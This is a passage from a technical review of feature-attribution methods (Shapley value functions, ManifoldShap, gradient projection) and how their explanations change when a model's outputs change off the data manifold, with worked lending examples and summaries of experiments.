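A model that returns 90 at (2, −2) and 0 everywhere else gives every real applicant a score of 0. For the applicant at (2, 2), $v(\{1\}) = 30$ and the other three values are 0, so the marginal attributions are (15, −15). Adding this model to any other would shift that applicant's attributions by (15, −15) without changing any real applicant's score.

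The two value functions are equal when the features are independent, because drawing the missing features from matching records is then the same as drawing them from all records. In that case, marginal values meet the requirement too. In the example, independent columns would produce all nine pairs of values, including (2, −2). Since $f$ and $g$ give that applicant different scores, they would no longer need the same explanation to meet the requirement, and the three-way contradiction would disappear.

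### The joint baseline value function

Yeh and colleagues looked for a value function that ignores unrealistic inputs but still fills in features by intervention. They also wanted protection against changes in regions that are merely rare. Under their definition of robustness, if two models satisfy

$$|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\, p(x) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x,$$

then their value functions may differ by at most $T\epsilon$, for some fixed $T$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the models may differ by 1 where the density is 0.01, and by 100 where it is 0.0001.

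Conditional values meet the requirement but fail this test. The proof uses two independent Gaussian features, the model $f_1 = x_1$ and an input $(0, t)$ with $t$ far in the tail. A modified model adds $C$ whenever $x_2 = t$. The density there is tiny, so the weighted change is tiny too. But conditional filling-in averages only over cases with $x_2 = t$, which all receive the extra $C$, so $v(\{2\})$ rises from 0 to $C$.

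This is a questionable reason to fault conditional values, because the prediction being explained also rises by $C$. Under ordinary efficiency, attributions sum to the prediction minus the average, so they must reflect that change. The definition of robustness therefore conflicts with efficiency whenever the explained input can be arbitrarily rare.

Yeh and colleagues accordingly change efficiency, along with several other axioms, so that each refers to the density $p$ as well as the model. Let $x'$ be a baseline input. Their axioms for a value function are:

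- *Linearity:* $v$ is linear in the model and also in the density.
- *Symmetry:* if the model, the density, the input and the baseline all treat two features alike, so does $v$.
- *Dummy:* a feature makes no difference to $v$ if neither the model nor the density depends on it.
- *Null player:* $v(\varnothing)$ depends only on the model and density at the baseline.
- *Efficiency:* $v$ for all features minus $v(\varnothing)$ equals $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$.
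- *Set relevance:* $v(S)$ depends on the model and density only at inputs that share the known values $x_S$.
- *Robustness:* the density-weighted condition above.

They prove that exactly one value function satisfies the whole list, the *joint baseline* value function:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

To see why, fix a set $S$ and replace $f$ and $p$ with versions that always use the values $x_S$ for the features in $S$. By set relevance, $v(S)$ doesn't change. The features in $S$ are now dummies, so $v(S)$ equals $v(\varnothing)$, which depends only on the new functions' values at the baseline, $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ and $p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. Since $v(S)$ is linear in each of these values, it must be a constant times their product, and efficiency sets the constant to 1.

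The multiplication by $p$ comes from the axiom of linearity in the density. The derivation doesn't use robustness, even though robustness motivated the exercise. Yeh and colleagues justify the linearity axiom by saying that a mixture of two data distributions should have the corresponding mixture of value functions. Conditional values violate it because they divide by the frequency of the known values, so someone who prefers them can reject the axiom.

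In the lending example, with (0, 0) as the baseline and probabilities in place of densities, the filled-in inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) never occur, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0$ for every model. All three lending models also have $v(\varnothing) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 2 \times \tfrac13$, so their attributions are (⅓, ⅓). The method meets the requirement, but it violates efficiency as usually stated, because the attributions sum to ⅔ instead of 2. It also violates the usual dummy axiom, because $x_2$ gets credit under $f$ even though $f$ does not depend on it.

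These numbers are attributions for the product of the score and the frequency of the applicant's record, not for the score itself. Taufiq and colleagues give an example where this is misleading. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard Gaussian features and let $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is $\exp(-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/2)/2\pi$, so multiplying it by $f$ cancels $x_1$. As a result, $x_1$ gets no credit even though it is the only feature the model uses, and any credit goes to $x_2$. Since the features are independent, correlation does not justify this result.

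### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues propose a different compromise, ManifoldShap, which keeps marginal filling-in but discards unrealistic combinations. The analyst first chooses a region $\mathcal{Z}$ that contains the input, such as all points above some density. Let $W_S$ be the random input that results when someone sets the features in $S$ to the values being explained. The value function is the average output over the cases where $W_S$ falls inside the region:

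$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(W_S) \mid W_S \in \mathcal{Z}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(W_S)\,\mathbf{1}(W_S \in \mathcal{Z})]}{\mathbb{P}(W_S \in \mathcal{Z})},$$

where $\mathbf{1}(W_S \in \mathcal{Z})$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. If setting one program input leaves the others alone, as Janzing and colleagues assume, the calculation is simple. One holds the known features fixed, draws the others from the whole population, redraws whenever the combination falls outside $\mathcal{Z}$, and averages the outputs.

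The denominator must be positive. If two continuous features lay exactly on a line, random draws would almost never land on it, so the analyst would have to widen the line into a band.

The robustness theorem shows that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ throughout $\mathcal{Z}$, their ManifoldShap value functions also differ by at most $\delta$. This is because both values average the models over the same distribution inside $\mathcal{Z}$, and the average difference can't exceed the largest one. With $\delta = 0$, this gives the requirement for $\mathcal{Z}$. If $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only points with density above $\epsilon$, the method also passes the test of Yeh and colleagues, with $T = 1/\epsilon$.

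Taufiq and colleagues also prove that marginal, conditional and joint baseline values all lack this robustness on any region that holds less than 100% of the probability. For marginal and conditional values, the proof adds a large constant to the model outside the region. If the region holds 99.9% of people and the constant is 1,000,000, the average prediction rises by 1,000, and $v(\varnothing)$ rises with it.

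This doesn't contradict the proof that conditional values meet the requirement, which concerned inputs that never occur. Here, the model's output changes for one real person in a thousand. An explanation should ignore those people only if there is a good reason to leave them out of $\mathcal{Z}$, such as corrupted records.

ManifoldShap satisfies a slightly modified form of efficiency, in which its attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over $\mathcal{Z}$. For the lender, let $\mathcal{Z}$ be a band around the line $x_1 = x_2$, narrow enough to exclude all unequal pairs. Fixing either feature at 2 then forces the other to be 2, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 2$ and all three models get (1, 1), as with conditional values.

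| Value function | $f = x_1$ | $g = x_2$ | $k = 11x_1 - 10x_2$ | Demand it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (22, −20) | The requirement |
| Conditional | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Dummy |
| Joint baseline, from (0, 0) | (⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓) | Dummy and efficiency |
| ManifoldShap, narrow band | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Dummy |

Taufiq and colleagues prove that ManifoldShap satisfies dummy when $\mathcal{Z}$ restricts each feature separately and allows all combinations, provided the unused feature always stays within its range. The narrow band doesn't have that shape. They defend the violation of dummy by comparing $f$ with a second model that equals $f$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$ and returns 0 outside. If the boundary of $\mathcal{Z}$ depends on $x_2$, the second model uses $x_2$. Nobody can distinguish the two models inside $\mathcal{Z}$, so they argue that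 giving $x_2$ zero credit would mislead. But the argument works equally well in reverse. If we start from the second model, $f$ matches it inside $\mathcal{Z}$ without using $x_2$, so giving $x_2$ any credit would mislead.

ManifoldShap differs from conditional values when the columns occasionally disagree. Suppose each column takes the values −2 and 2 equally often, and the two differ in 10% of records. If $\mathcal{Z}$ includes all four combinations, ManifoldShap never discards a draw and gives $f$ the marginal attributions (2, 0), while conditional values give (1.2, 0.8). If the analyst excludes the mismatched records as outliers, ManifoldShap gives (1, 1). Conditional values approach (1, 1) gradually as mismatches become rarer, but ManifoldShap changes only when the analyst redraws the boundary of $\mathcal{Z}$.

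Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a larger $\mathcal{Z}$ brings the attributions closer to the causal effects that marginal values measure, but exposes them to more of the model's behaviour far from the data. They prove that, among value functions that average the model over some distribution and are robust on $\mathcal{Z}$, none uses a distribution closer to the interventional one than theirs. Others can be equally close, because any way of redistributing the discarded probability within $\mathcal{Z}$ gives the same distance.

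### When models almost agree

Two separately trained models rarely agree exactly, so it also matters whether *small* differences on the data can produce large differences in explanations. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, study this by measuring the distance between models as the mean squared difference of their predictions on real data. For conditional Shapley values $\phi_i$, they prove that

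$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi_i(f_1, X) - \phi_i(f_2, X))^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f_1(X) - f_2(X))^2\big].$$

If two models' predictions are close on average, so are their conditional explanations. When the average distance between the predictions is zero, the explanations are the same for almost every real input.

Marginal values have no such guarantee when features are dependent. If mixing records produces combinations with probability zero in the data, the marginal explanation may not be well defined as a function of the model's behaviour on the data. Miroshnikov and colleagues show this with a rectangle that contains no data, although each feature's range within it includes values that occur in the data. A model that returns 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere is zero on all the data but has non-zero marginal attributions. The model that returned 90 at (2, −2) is a discrete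 version of this example.

Even if every combination is possible, marginal explanations can be *unbounded*: an arbitrarily small change in predictions on the data can come with an arbitrarily large change in attributions. This happens if, for some pair of features $i$ and $j$,

$$\sup_{A,\,B}\; \frac{P_i(A)\,P_j(B)}{P_{ij}(A \times B)}\,\big(P_i(A) + P_j(B)\big) = \infty,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are sets of values that occur together with positive probability. The fraction compares how often random mixing produces such a combination with how often the data contain it. If the ratio can grow without limit for values that aren't themselves too rare, marginal explanations have no stability guarantee. They are stable only with respect to differences measured on mixed records as well as real ones.

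One of their examples applies to the lender. Suppose each column equals the same underlying quantity, with standard deviation 1, plus its own small error with standard deviation $\delta$, and the model is $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{\delta}$. If $\delta = 0.01$, the model's typical output on real applicants is about 0.14, but an applicant at (2, 2) gets a score of 0 with marginal attributions of (20, −20). If $\delta = 0.0001$, the typical output falls to 0.014 and the attributions grow to (200, −200). So as $\delta$ shrinks, the model's outputs on real applicants get closer to 0, but its attributions move further from the (0, 0) of a model that always returns 0.

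With Gaussian errors, the support is the whole plane, so marginal values formally meet the requirement in this example. The exact requirement therefore misses an instability that anyone retraining a model might encounter, but the continuity result detects it.

Miroshnikov and colleagues propose grouping dependent features and giving each group a single attribution. If the groups are independent of each other, their marginal and conditional values are equal. The lender's two columns together get 2 under $f$, $g$ and $k$, and all three demands hold at the level of groups. However, the explanation no longer distinguishes the columns, which was the point in dispute. Ordinary correlation can also miss dependence when forming the groups. In a simulation where two features traced a noisy circle, clustering by correlation separated them, but clustering by a measure based on mutual information kept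 them together. Real groups are rarely fully independent, so their marginal and conditional values usually agree only approximately.

### Worst-case bounds

Lin and colleagues bound the change in a single explanation instead of the average over the data. For Shapley values with $d$ features,

$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x)\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\; \max |f - f'| .$$

The maximum is taken over the data's support for exact conditional values, and over every input the model accepts for marginal values or values that use a fixed baseline. If two models agree on the support, the first bound is zero, so exact conditional values meet the requirement, but the second bound can be large.

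An intermediate result is more informative, because it covers every degree of realism in between. Let $Q$ be the probability that a filled-in input is realistic, and suppose both models' outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$. Then

$$|v_f(S) - v_{f'}(S)| \;\le\; Q \max_{\text{data}} |f - f'| + 2B(1 - Q).$$

With exact conditional filling-in, $Q = 1$ and the last term disappears. In the three-value lending example, marginal filling-in holds $x_1$ at 2 and draws a matching $x_2$ a third of the time, so $Q = \tfrac13$. For $f$ and $g$, which agree on the data and have $B = 2$, the bound is about 2.7. The actual difference is 2, because $v(\{1\})$ is 2 for $f$ and 0 for $g$. If a method only occasionally queries unrealistic inputs and the model's outputs are bounded, the model's behavior on those inputs can change the explanation only by a limited amount.

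These bounds favour conditional values only if some inputs are impossible, rather than just rare. With Gaussian data, both maxima are taken over the same points, so the guarantees are identical. The result of Miroshnikov and colleagues still distinguishes the methods in that case, because it weights each difference by how often the input occurs.

Lin and colleagues also find that conditional values have a weaker guarantee than marginal ones when the model stays fixed and the *input* changes slightly. If $L$ is the model's greatest rate of change, the marginal value function also changes at a rate of at most $L$, but the bound for the conditional one is $L + 2BM$, where $M$ is an upper bound on how quickly the distribution of the missing features shifts as the known ones change. For two standardized Gaussian features, their formula gives $M = 0$ at zero correlation, about 1.5 at a correlation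 of 0.9 and about 5 at 0.99, and $M$ grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

Conditional values therefore have the weakest guarantee against input changes where the requirement matters most. But a weak guarantee doesn't prove that the explanations are unstable. When two columns are exact duplicates, no finite $M$ exists, yet the conditional attributions for $f$ are each half the score and change as smoothly as the score does. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative.

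### Which demand to drop

Proofs can settle which demands are compatible. No value function can give the lender's three models one shared explanation, assign nothing to unused columns and still account for the full score. Anyone who claims to have reconciled the two camps must therefore have changed one of these demands, and it is useful to ask which one.

Proofs can't settle whether to give up the dummy axiom or the requirement, because a uniqueness theorem depends on which axioms are chosen. Yeh and colleagues obtain a single answer by requiring linearity in the data density, and Taufiq and colleagues show that the same answer fails under a different definition of robustness. Both results are correct. Someone checking whether a lender feeds a banned column into its model has reason to keep the dummy axiom, whereas someone worried that the lender has tampered with the model's off-manifold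 outputs has reason to keep the requirement. Experiments are needed to find out how much either of them loses, which depends on how much explanations of real models change when only those outputs change.

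## Controlled tests: change the model off the data and see whether the explanation moves

A symmetry test makes a change that should not affect an explanation, then measures how much the explanation changes. For data-manifold symmetry, the test changes a model's outputs on inputs that never occur. Researchers have tested related symmetries this way by transforming the input or rewriting the model's formula, and their results show some of the ways such a test can mislead.

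### Transforming the input

Crabbé and van der Schaar test explanations of models whose predictions stay the same under a group $G$ of input transformations, such as shifting a heartbeat recording in time. Their *equivariance score* measures how closely the highlighted part of an input moves with the input:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}_G(E, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} s\big[E(f, gx),\; g\,E(f, x)\big].$$

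Here $|G|$ is the number of transformations, $gx$ is the transformed input and $s$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two explanations have the same pattern. Some explanations, such as a list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction, should not change when the input is transformed. For those, the *invariance score* compares $E(f, gx)$ with $E(f, x)$ directly.

A signal with three time steps has three cyclic shifts, counting the shift by zero. If a method highlights the first step, giving (1, 0, 0), it should give (0, 1, 0) after the signal is shifted by one step. A method that always returned (1, 0, 0) would have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so its score would be ⅓.

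Crabbé and van der Schaar computed these scores for models of heartbeats, molecules, 3D shapes, film reviews and three sets of images. They used 1,000 test examples for heartbeats and shapes, 433 for molecules and 500 for each of the others. They sampled 50 reorderings of each molecule's atoms and each 3D shape's points because there are too many possible orders to try them all.

Five of the seven models were exactly invariant, so any score below 1 was due to the explanation method. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation scored below 1 because both compare the input with random values that aren't transformed with it. Methods that rank training examples by the model's loss were consistently invariant, while those that rank them using an internal layer of the network were invariant only if that layer was.

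The other two models were image classifiers whose predictions stayed approximately invariant to rotations and reflections throughout training, but their gradients lost their equivariance. A nearly symmetric model can therefore have explanations that are far from symmetric.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose repairing explanations that should be invariant by averaging them over the transformations. On heartbeats and clothing images, the invariance score rose as they averaged over more transformations and reached 1 when they included all of them. But their theory assumes a finite group, and the repair doesn't extend to data-manifold symmetry. The lender's models $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$ agree on every real applicant, and their marginal attributions at (2, 2) are $(2 + 2c, -2c)$. There are infinitely many such models and no natural range of $c$ to average over, so the result depends on the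 range chosen. Averaging over all $c$ between −10 and 10 gives (2, 0), but averaging between −11 and 10 gives (1, 1).

### Rewriting the model

A test of implementation invariance instead changes how a model computes its outputs without changing any output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested AttnLRP this way. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When a model multiplies two quantities, AttnLRP splits the credit for the product equally between them.

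At (2, 3, 4), the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ outputs 24. If the network computes it as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, $x_3$ gets 12 and the product $x_1 x_2$ gets the other 12, which splits into 6 and 6, so the attributions are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ instead, the attributions are (12, 6, 6), although the function is the same.

You and colleagues then built two small attention networks that had identical weights and differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. Both classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with about 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79. For Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out, the correlation was exactly 1. The networks left out the softmax step of an ordinary transformer because it prevents the multiplications from being reordered. The result therefore suggests a problem in ordinary transformers,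 but the experiment didn't measure it in them.

Integrated Gradients passed this test, but its attributions correlated at −0.37 with those of leave-one-out, so two methods can share a symmetry and still disagree. Leave-one-out is a doubtful reference here because it sets one pixel at a time to zero, which You et al. acknowledge may produce inputs unlike the data.

A fair test changes only the model. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes this point about implementation invariance, which compares two models under one shared explanation set-up. For the data-manifold requirement, the baseline, the background data and any estimate of the data distribution must be the same for both models. Random sampling can also change an explanation even when the model and set-up stay the same. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues measured this noise by explaining the same model twice and comparing the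 results.

### Two models that agree on identical columns

Lin and colleagues tested the requirement with a version of the lender's duplicated column. They generated four Gaussian features, of which only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, with correlation $\rho$. They compared two logistic regression models, which pass a weighted sum of the features through a curve to give a probability. The weights were (5, 0, 3, 1) in one model and (0, 5, 3, 1) in the other. At $\rho = 1$ the first two columns are identical, so the models agree on every real input.

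At that setting, the two models had almost identical conditional Shapley values, but their marginal values and their values based on a fixed baseline could differ greatly. For example, both models return a probability of 0.993 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = x_4 = 0$. With a baseline of zeros, the first model's attributions are 0.493 for $x_1$ and 0 for its copy, $x_2$, and the second model's are the reverse.

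Lin and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the Shapley formula with four alternatives, including LIME and leave-one-out. How a method fills in missing features therefore matters more than how it combines the resulting outputs.

They also lowered $\rho$, and the advantage of conditional values shrank, as one would expect. At a lower correlation, the two models disagree about many real inputs and *should* get different explanations, so only the setting $\rho = 1$ tests the requirement itself.

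A companion experiment kept the model fixed and changed the input. Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 500 examples and added random perturbations of various sizes to 50 test inputs, which gave 2,500 pairs of original and perturbed inputs. At $\rho = 1$, the largest changes in conditional Shapley values exceeded those in marginal and baseline values, which agrees with the weaker guarantee they had proved for conditional values. But a random perturbation almost always makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ unequal, so nearly all the perturbed inputs were off the data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that conditional values, which meet the requirement, are less stable from one real input to another.

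### The ManifoldShap experiment

Taufiq and colleagues altered a model outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. Their two Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.85, and the original model returns $x_1$. The altered model is

$$g_\delta(x) = x_1 + \delta\, x_2\, \mathbf{1}(x \notin \mathcal{Z}),$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the region and $\delta = 5$. Both models had a test error of 0. Gaussian data have no impossible inputs, so this experiment tests the version of the requirement that uses a high-density region.

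For 500 data points, Taufiq and colleagues recorded which feature had the larger attribution. With marginal values, $x_1$ came first at every point under the original model, but $x_2$ came first at more than half of them under the altered one. This happened because marginal filling-in often produces points outside the region $\mathcal{Z}$. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is the exact 99.9% region, about 16% of randomly mixed pairs fall outside it, compared with 0.1% of real ones.

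ManifoldShap discards mixed inputs outside $\mathcal{Z}$, and its explanations changed much less. It ranked $x_2$ first at 4% of points under the original model and at about 10% under the altered one. In theory, its explanations should not have changed, because the models agree inside $\mathcal{Z}$. Taufiq and colleagues estimated the region with a neural network, and errors in that estimate are a likely cause of the change.

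Conditional values ranked $x_2$ first at more than 30% of points even under the *original* model. Taufiq and colleagues regard this as misleading, since that model never uses $x_2$. But it has nothing to do with off-manifold outputs. With a correlation of 0.85, the conditional attributions of the original model are

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.425\,x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.425\,x_2 .$$

The second is larger in magnitude whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $0.85x_2$, as it does for about 32% of the data. The experiment therefore reproduces what the definition implies.

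Taufiq and colleagues measured errors by treating the original model's marginal values as the truth and rescaling all attributions so that their absolute values sum to 1. After the alteration, ManifoldShap's errors were the most concentrated around 0. How much an explanation moves between the original and altered models is better evidence about the requirement, because measuring it doesn't require deciding which explanation was right.

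Taufiq and colleagues also examined two models whose off-manifold behaviour hides their use of a protected feature, one for a criminal-justice dataset and one for a dataset on crime in US communities. They tested each on 500 held-out records. ManifoldShap ranked the protected feature first for most records, while marginal and conditional values both ranked other features first more often than the protected one. The conditional values did this because features were correlated, so meeting the requirement was not enough to expose the models' use of the protected feature. Rawal and colleagues use models of this kind to check whether a scoring method can detect misleading explanations.

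### An explanation that never moves also passes

A method that assigns zero to every feature meets the requirement, so the test needs a control. After changing the model off the data, the tester should also change it *on* the data and check that the explanation changes.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares three models that differ in how they use a variable $X_1$. The first model does not use $X_1$, and the second does. The third gives the same outputs as the first on all the data but responds to $X_1$ elsewhere. All four gradient methods tested gave $X_1$ a score of 0 for the first model. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave it 0.50 for the second model and 0.25 for the third. Integrated Gradients and a variant for time series gave it 0.40 for the second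 and 0.20 for the third.

The four methods passed the control, since they distinguished the first model from the second. They failed the test because they gave the third model a different score from the first, when the two should have matched. A purely off-manifold change moved the scores half as far as use of the variable did.

Lin and colleagues ran a more drastic control, following a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. They took a network trained to predict the quality of white wines from 11 measurements and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Once every layer was random, the attributions from Shapley values, LIME and similar methods had almost no correlation with the originals. Attributions from Integrated Gradients, and from multiplying the gradient by the input, still correlated with the originals at about 0.5. Both methods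 multiply by the input's values, which stay the same when the weights change, and this probably explains some of the remaining similarity.

Randomizing a network is a useful way to detect explanations that hardly depend on the model. But it changes the outputs everywhere, so a method that depended *only* on off-manifold outputs would also pass. A control for the requirement should change the model's behaviour on real inputs and change its behaviour elsewhere as little as possible.

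Even that isn't enough if only the size of the prediction changes. Suppose a method takes the prediction minus the average and divides it equally among the features. It meets the requirement because it uses only outputs on the data, and it responds whenever the explained prediction changes. Yet it can't distinguish an important feature from an irrelevant one. The tester has to change which feature matters while keeping the explained prediction the same to reveal this flaw.

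Two independent features with mean 0 are enough for this test. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ both return 2 at (2, 2) but disagree on many other real inputs. Replacing the first model with the second changes the conditional Shapley values at (2, 2) from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Equal division fails the test because it gives (1, 1) for both models.

### Should testable symmetries define interpretability?

Barbiero and colleagues would extend this approach from testing explanations to defining interpretability itself. They hypothesize that a model is interpretable to a particular person if it satisfies four symmetries:

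- *Inference equivariance:* the person can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the person's own terms and reasoning from there gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
- *Information invariance:* the model can work from a much smaller summary of the input without losing anything relevant to the prediction.
- *Concept-closure invariance:* the model's concepts apply to the same objects as the person's. Translating "black" as "noir" preserves the concept, but translating it as "un" does not.
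- *Structural invariance:* the model belongs to a class that the person can reason about. A student who thinks only in terms of weighted sums can't simulate a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

These are properties of a model in relation to a person, whereas data-manifold symmetry is a property of an explanation method, and its definition doesn't involve a user. Satisfying it would not make a model interpretable in Barbiero and colleagues' sense. They argue that feature attribution in general fails to ensure information invariance, because it works with the original inputs, such as individual pixels, and doesn't guarantee that a smaller summary exists.

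The two proposals also treat unrealistic inputs differently. As Barbiero and colleagues state it, inference equivariance covers every possible input. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, that means about $10^{30}$ inputs, nearly all of them noise. Someone who could predict every real applicant's score but not the score at (2, −2) would not satisfy inference equivariance. Two models that agree on all the data could therefore differ in how interpretable they are, but the data-manifold requirement does not let that difference affect explanations of real inputs.

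The four symmetries are not yet ready for laboratory testing. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, a 2026 follow-up by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, reduces them to three and turns each into a constraint whose violations can be measured numerically. Developers can also penalize violations during training or design a network that cannot violate the constraint. Under one constraint, a model's output must not change if the concepts it relies on stay the same. If a model classifies an object as an apple because it is small and round, changing the picture's background should not change the classification.

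Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that the framework doesn't link broken symmetries to concrete failures. The objection is partly answered for data-manifold symmetry, because an auditor who relies on marginal values can miss a protected feature. But in the examples above, someone designed the model to mislead. Lin and colleagues and Taufiq and colleagues also wrote their altered models by hand, so their experiments show that the explanations can change a lot, but not how often ordinary training produces a difference large enough to mislead anyone.

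Joshi and colleagues also object that favouring symmetries which suit human understanding risks a "streetlight effect". Researchers might study the structure that fits their symmetries and overlook other structure that affects a model's behaviour. The large coefficients of the lender's third model, $11x_1 - 10x_2$, are an example, because an explanation that meets the data-manifold requirement can't reveal them.

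### Interventions inside a network

A similar problem arises when researchers experiment on a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In *activation patching*, they run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and see how the output changes. This can create a combination of activations that no real input produces, just as marginal filling-in can create an applicant who doesn't exist. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. With enough patches, combinations can fall outside any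 shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

Grant and colleagues then examined three common kinds of intervention in language models, and each produced activations measurably further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate a result. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $v$ doesn't change the layer's output. Unnatural activations are harmful when they switch on a pathway that real inputs never use. The output may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, seeming to confirm a hypothesis about a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

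Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A patch that leaves a layer's overall output unchanged can still misrepresent the individual multiplications within it. As a first remedy, Grant and colleagues penalised unnatural activations while training one of these interventions on a 7-billion-parameter language model. The penalty brought the activations closer to the natural range, and the intervention predicted the model's behaviour as accurately as before.

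## Gradient explanations of images and the directions the data allow

Even at a real image, a gradient depends on how the model behaves off the data manifold. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one pixel alone, and real photographs don't vary one pixel at a time.

### The two parts of a gradient

The directions that lead from a point on a smooth manifold to other realistic inputs form the *tangent space* at that point. For a handwritten digit, these might include slanting or thickening the strokes, which changes many pixels together. Any gradient splits into a part in the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. The tangent part measures how fast the output changes as the input moves along the data, so two models that agree on the data must share it, but their perpendicular parts can differ.

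For the lender with the duplicated column, the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, whose tangent space is spanned by (1, 1).

| Model | Gradient | Part along the line | Perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, −½) |
| $g = x_2$ | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (−½, ½) |
| $k = 11x_1 - 10x_2$ | (11, −10) | (½, ½) | (10½, −10½) |

The plain gradient therefore violates data-manifold symmetry, entirely because of its perpendicular part. For images, this part can differ in more directions. If handwritten digits of 784 pixels can vary in 30 ways, 754 perpendicular directions remain.

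### How far the gradient can change

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that a model's outputs on the data place almost no limit on its gradient. Their proof uses coordinates in which some axes run along the manifold and the others measure the distance from it. They add each of these distances, multiplied by any chosen slope, to the original function. The added terms are zero on the manifold, where the distances are zero, but they change the gradient there by the chosen slopes. In the lender's models, $c(x_1 - x_2)$ is a term of this kind.

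So for any classifier and any target picture, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data and has a gradient close to the target. If the manifold has $d$ dimensions, the images have $D$ pixels and all entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error is at most $d/D$. With 30 dimensions and 784 pixels, that is about 0.04. This bound is weaker than it looks, because even a blank map has an error of only 0.0125 if 5% of the target's pixels are at 0.5 and the rest are at 0. The stronger result is that the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold can be chosen exactly.

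Anders and colleagues also altered networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The target explanation showed the number 42, whatever the input image. The altered networks' explanations had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The altered networks matched the originals only approximately, so the experiment tested near agreement rather than exact agreement.

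### Projecting explanations onto the tangent space

Their remedy is to discard the perpendicular part. If $P$ is the projection onto the tangent space at $x$, then any two models $f$ and $g$ that agree on the data satisfy

$$P\,\nabla f(x) = P\,\nabla g(x),$$

so the projected gradient meets the requirement. Anders and colleagues give the example of a loan model with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. Tax is always 40% of income, so adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the model changes no applicant's score. But the gradient for gender, income and tax becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look negligible. After projection, both versions get (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Tax receives some credit under the original model, which never uses it, so the projection violates the dummy axiom.

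Projection also depends on the units. Suppose the lender's first department records its figure in dollars and the second in cents, so the applicant's values are 2 and 200. The data line is now $x_2 = 100x_1$, and projecting the gradient of $f$ onto it gives about (0.0001, 0.01). Multiplying by the inputs assigns nearly all of the score of 2 to the second column, whereas the split would be (1, 1) if both columns were in dollars. Pixels share a scale, so the problem is less serious for images than for tables.

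The guarantee is also weaker for Integrated Gradients, because the proof assumes that the whole path from the baseline stays on the manifold, and a path from a black image to a photograph generally doesn't. Anders and colleagues use the projection at the photograph for the whole path and report that this works better in practice.

For the digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues estimated the tangent space by fitting a 30-dimensional plane to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. The nearest neighbours of a CIFAR10 photograph are often unrelated pictures, so they had to train a separate network for that dataset, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. After projection, the original and altered networks had similar explanations. Even when they altered networks specifically to change the projected explanations, the results resembled the 42 much less than the unprojected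 explanations had.

This is encouraging, but projection would produce some of this similarity between any two maps, because it builds both from the same 30 patterns. The number 42 may also be hard to form from patterns of shirts and shoes, so a target that looked like a different garment would have been a harder test.

### Measurements on unaltered classifiers

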